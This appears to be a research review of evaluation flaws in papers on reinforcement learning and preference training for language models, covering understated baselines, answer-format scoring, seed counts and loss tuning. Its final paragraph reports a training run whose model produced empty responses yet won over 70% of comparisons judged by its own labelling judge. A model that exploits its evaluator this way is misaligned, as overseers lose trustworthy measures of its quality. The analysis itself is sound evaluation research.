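*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) compares the starting scores published in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning with existing measurements, without running any models. The measurements are either official Qwen figures or results from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which tested many models in a standardized way. In most of the papers, the published starting score was far too low, and in several, the trained model scored below the correctly measured starting score. Better prompts, sampling settings or answer parsing could have raised scores as much as the training did.

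A blog post summarizing the audit, Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, lists the suspected fault in each paper.

| What the paper trained on | Suspected fault in the starting score |
|---|---|
| Random, incorrect and other spurious rewards | Far below other measurements of the same model |
| A reward for confident answers | Answers in a format the scorer did not expect |
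| A single problem with a correct answer | Unsuitable temperature, and different evaluation before and after training |
| A reward for the model's certainty about its own output | No worked examples in the prompt, and a poor output format |
| The probability of the reference answer, without a checker | Temperature of 0, which the model's documentation advises against |
| Lower entropy, without labels | Temperature too low |
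| Agreement among the model's own answers | Below other measurements, perhaps because of temperature or prompt |

According to the same post, the untrained model beat the one trained to be confident when the standard answer format was used. The paper on single-problem training reported that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the starting score as 51.7%, which would cut the gain from 37.6 points to 21.9.

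The best-documented case is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model in the spurious-rewards study. Shao and colleagues reported a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points over three seeds, and two other research groups also reported about 64%. The next table subtracts the higher starting score from the final scores in the version of the study that Chandak and colleagues audited. The gains in that version differ slightly from the later ones given above.

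| Reward | Published gain | Final score | Gain over a start of 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 28.8 | 78.2 | 13.9 |
| Majority vote | 26.5 | 75.9 | 11.6 |
| Incorrect | 24.6 | 74.0 | 9.7 |
| Correct, one training problem | 24.4 | 73.8 | 9.5 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| Format | 16.4 | 65.8 | 1.5 |

The correction removes half of the gain from correct rewards and nearly all of the gain from the format reward. The share of the correct-reward gain that random rewards reproduce falls from 74% to 47%. The 7.4-point difference between correct and random rewards stays the same, because both runs begin from the same checkpoint and the starting score cancels out. A random-reward control therefore measures the value of correct rewards even if the researchers got the starting score wrong.

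### Scoring the trained model again too

The subtraction in the table assumes that a better evaluation would raise the starting model's score and leave the trained model's score unchanged. If it raised both by 15 points, the published gains would be correct. Checking this requires evaluating both models with the same improved method, which Chandak and colleagues did not do. They ask researchers to release their trained models and individual outputs so that others can run this check.

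Wu and colleagues note that the prompt template in these experiments did not suit Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so its initial accuracy was probably underestimated. They also scored the untrained model without the template, always taking the most likely next token, and found that the gains from reinforcement learning mostly brought the model up to that score. This is some evidence that much of what the model learned was how to handle the template.

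In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team responds to the concern about prompts. The team says its findings hold across several prompts, and agrees that differences in prompts make absolute scores hard to compare between papers. Its placeholder-text prompt raised the untrained model to 68.8%, a better result than with Qwen's default prompt or the one Hochlehnert and colleagues used. This weakens the team's claim about random rewards, because the model trained with them reached 70.8%, only two points higher. But the trained model might improve by as much with a better prompt, so the comparison needs a search for the best prompt for each model.

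Correcting the baseline score does not show what caused the gain that remains. The 13.9-point gain with correct rewards could still come partly from better formatting, practice on similar problems or a shift towards writing code. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links the conflicting results on single-example training and inaccurate rewards to how well the model already suits the task. Even perfectly accurate scores for one model before and after training would not separate these causes.

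### The same outputs, read twice

Evaluation programs have to find the answer in a model's text, and training may teach the model to put it where the program looks. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much of a gain arises this way by scoring the same outputs twice. One set of scores came from answer-reading programs copied from public code, many of which look first for a box around the final answer. The other came from a program that accepts a clearly stated answer, boxed or not.

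Across 500 questions from a science benchmark, a program that reads only boxed answers measured a gain of 30.6 points for the trained Qwen2.5-7B over the untrained version, while Lyu's program measured 9.8. On one question about average speed from the same benchmark, the untrained model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained model put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but the program that reads only boxes marked only the trained model correct.

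Lyu tested four pairs of released models with about 7 billion parameters, each trained on mathematics, on multiple-choice questions about other subjects. The average gain was 22.5 points when scored by the public programs and 4.0 points when scored by Lyu's program, so 82% of the gain came from answer format. That share was 77% when language models read the responses instead, and still 79% when the prompt explicitly asked for a boxed answer.

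These results do not settle the dispute over MATH-500. There and on GSM8K, both the untrained and the trained models boxed almost every answer that Lyu's program could read, and programs that read boxed answers showed almost no gain from format. Format also explained almost none of the gain for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different recipe. Lyu chose the prompts and applied some of the programs to benchmarks that the programs' developers had not used them for, so the 82% does not correct any published score.

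Other differences between evaluations can favour the trained model. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns about unequal evaluation budgets and training that turns abstentions into confident answers. Guessing instead of abstaining can raise a model's score without any gain in knowledge.

### Which gains survived a common test

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated the starting checkpoints and the trained models with the same software and hardware, choosing suitable prompts and sampling settings for each model. They used ten random seeds for the small AIME and AMC competition sets and three for larger benchmarks such as MATH-500. The seeds affect only how answers are sampled from a finished model.

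One re-evaluation first measured how much a score can change without any training. Across 20 seeds, the same model's accuracy on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature could also change a score by up to 15 points, and running the same test on different computing clusters changed it by up to 8. Switching between two evaluation packages left one model's AIME 2024 score at 26.6% but changed another's from 22.2% to 17.7%.

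The table gives the change from the starting checkpoint, in percentage points, for a selection of models trained with reinforcement learning.

| Starting checkpoint | Trained model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Open-RS2 | −0.8 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 2.9 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 12.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LIMR | 12.2 | 10.0 | −0.9 |
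| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero | 15.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 19.3 | 16.4 | 15.7 |

The starting checkpoint made a large difference. R1-Distill-1.5B had already learned from a strong reasoning model's solutions, and most attempts to improve it further failed. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. DeepScaleR was the only model built on R1-Distill-1.5B with clear gains across benchmarks.

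Gains over the Qwen base models were larger and held up on MATH-500. On AIME 2025, which is newer, the three models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored almost the same as their starting checkpoint. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting to older benchmarks. On MATH-500, all three scored below Qwen's instruction-tuned version, which scored 82.9%. Open-Reasoner-Zero was the exception, and beat the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on five of the six benchmarks.

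SFT on reasoning traces generalized better to AIME 2025, where OpenThinker scored 26.0% and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.3%. But a stronger model generated the traces, so this is not a fair comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning.

### How many seeds a gain needs

Suppose the scores of two models vary across seeds with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the true difference between their averages is $d$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

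$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(s_1^2 + s_2^2)}{d^2}$$

seeds. The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection.

R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If a trained version varies just as much and is truly 5 points better, the formula gives

$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times (4.8^2 + 4.8^2)}{5^2} \approx 14.5$$

or 15 seeds for each model. A 3-point gain needs 41 seeds and a 2-point gain needs 91. The ten seeds that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend as a minimum can reliably detect a gain of about 6 points. In their results, DeepScaleR's 8.3-point lead is 3.2 times its standard error, while Open-RS2's 2.6-point lead is smaller than its standard error of 2.9.

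Running more seeds does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having few problems. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and a different 30 of the same kind would give a different average. For R1-Distill-1.5B, the choice of problems adds about 6.7 points of uncertainty to the score, however many times the model attempts each one. Some of this uncertainty cancels when two models are tested on the same problems, but a model may still improve on these 30 and not on another set.

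Evaluating one model with several sampling seeds also doesn't show whether a second training run would work as well. Repeated evaluation is enough for a claim about one released model, but testing a claim about the training method requires repeating the training and using the same formula with the spread across training runs.

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) compares eight preference losses on three models over five seeds. The authors' variant of SimPO, TPO-S, beat SimPO on IFEval by 2.6 points on Ministral-3-8B and by 0.3 points on a DeepSeek model. They describe the smaller lead as within noise. Given the reported spreads, five seeds were enough to confirm the 2.6-point lead, but confirming a true lead of 0.3 points would take about 40.

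### Older losses with a fair start

New preference losses are especially exposed to the second fault, unequal tuning. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* retested ORPO and ASFT, two losses that combine SFT and preference training in a single stage. ORPO adds an SFT term to a preference term,

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_c - r_r)\big), \qquad r = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for an answer after correcting for length, and $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the values for the chosen and rejected answers. The original loss has no adjustable strength parameter, which amounts to setting $\beta = 1$. ASFT uses the same $r$ but pushes each answer up or down separately, without comparing the two.

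The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, starting from either the pretrained model or a version that had already undergone SFT on the same dataset. They used the same data so that the SFT stage would not add new knowledge. They also tried both one and two epochs for the single-stage runs, so that extra training alone would not give the two-stage runs an advantage. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

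| Training | From the pretrained model | From the SFT model, with the SFT term | From the SFT model, preference term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 14.8 | 13.4 | 24.1 |
| ASFT | 14.5 | 11.4 | 16.4 |
| DPO | – | – | 23.4 |

The SFT model scored 6.7. DPO scored 8.6 points higher than single-stage ORPO, but when ORPO also started from the SFT model and dropped its own SFT term, it scored 0.7 points higher than DPO. The separate SFT stage helped only when the second stage had no SFT term.

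The study reports that adding an SFT stage and tuning $\beta$ raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT, which brought both level with DPO. These figures probably measure only the effect of tuning $\beta$ on models that already had SFT, since the study's table shows that the SFT stage alone raised ORPO by 9.3 points.

When each loss was tuned over at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates, most differences between losses became small. On summaries of Reddit posts, seven of the eight losses won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons, and ASFT won 87.2%. With 500 test prompts, the standard error of each win rate is more than a point, so these results can't reliably rank the top seven. The SFT model won only 35.6%, which is much stronger evidence for the preference stage than for any particular loss, although extra training may explain some of the gap.

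Default settings can still make an older loss look bad. Xu and colleagues used published defaults for most methods, and with the DeepSeek model, ORPO scored 52.6 on IFEval while DPO scored 65.1. In the other study, the two losses were about equal on AlpacaEval 2 after SFT and careful tuning. The studies used different benchmarks and models, but a 12.5-point gap at default settings is poor evidence that ORPO is the worse loss.

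### When an SFT stage levels the field

Xu and colleagues also tested whether their ranking of losses would hold when preference training follows SFT, as it usually does. They ran preference training directly on three models, then repeated it on two of them after SFT on about 200,000 chat conversations. The scores are preference accuracy on UltraFeedback, which here means how often a model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

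| Model | Spread across seven losses, direct training | Spread across the same losses, after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 11.8 points (43.4 to 55.2) | 0.6 points (49.0 to 49.6) |
| Ministral-3-8B | 15.0 points (45.2 to 60.2) | 4.2 points (47.0 to 51.2) |

An SFT stage removed almost all of the difference between loss functions on the DeepSeek model and most of it on Ministral. The losses without a reference model still led by 2 to 4 points on Ministral, so the choice of loss may still have mattered there.

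Xu and colleagues attribute the narrow band to the DeepSeek model having already learned most of the preferences during SFT. That explanation fits badly with the model's accuracy of about 49%, which is no better than guessing. The band may instead be narrow because the measure, which doesn't correct for the reference model, responds to something other than answer quality, such as length. The replication also gives no score for the SFT model before preference training, so it can't show whether any of the seven losses improved the model. The band is therefore evidence only against ranking these losses by preference accuracy.

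### Actively chosen pairs against random ones

A new way of choosing data needs a fair baseline too. In online DPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt during training, and a judge labels some of the resulting pairs. Active selection is meant to pick the most useful pairs for the judge to label. *Random Is Hard to Beat* compared active selection with random selection, using the same number of labels and training steps.

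The active method first picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs for which DPO's implied rewards differed most. The researchers tested four models with several judges on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, using three seeds. Random selection had the higher average win rate over the SFT model in 17 of the 27 combinations. With GPT-5 as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B won 54.7% of comparisons after training on random pairs and 49.0% after training on actively chosen ones. Active selection also took 20.2 times as long per round of labelling and training.

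Active selection showed its clearest advantage for Gemma-2B on harmlessness. With two of the judges, random selection lowered general benchmark scores by an average of 9.6 and 12.4 points, while active selection left them almost unchanged. The standard deviations for random selection were 15.9 and 14.1 points, which suggests that scores collapsed in some runs rather than falling steadily in all of them. Active selection did not reliably prevent such collapses. On general instructions with one of those judges, it lowered Llama-3.2-3B's benchmark scores by an average of 9.4 points, while random selection raised them by 1.1.

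Win rates alone could hide this damage, because the judge that labelled the training pairs also scored the results. In one Gemma-2B run, all 16 sampled responses were empty from step 500 onwards, yet the model's win rate over the SFT model was above 70%.
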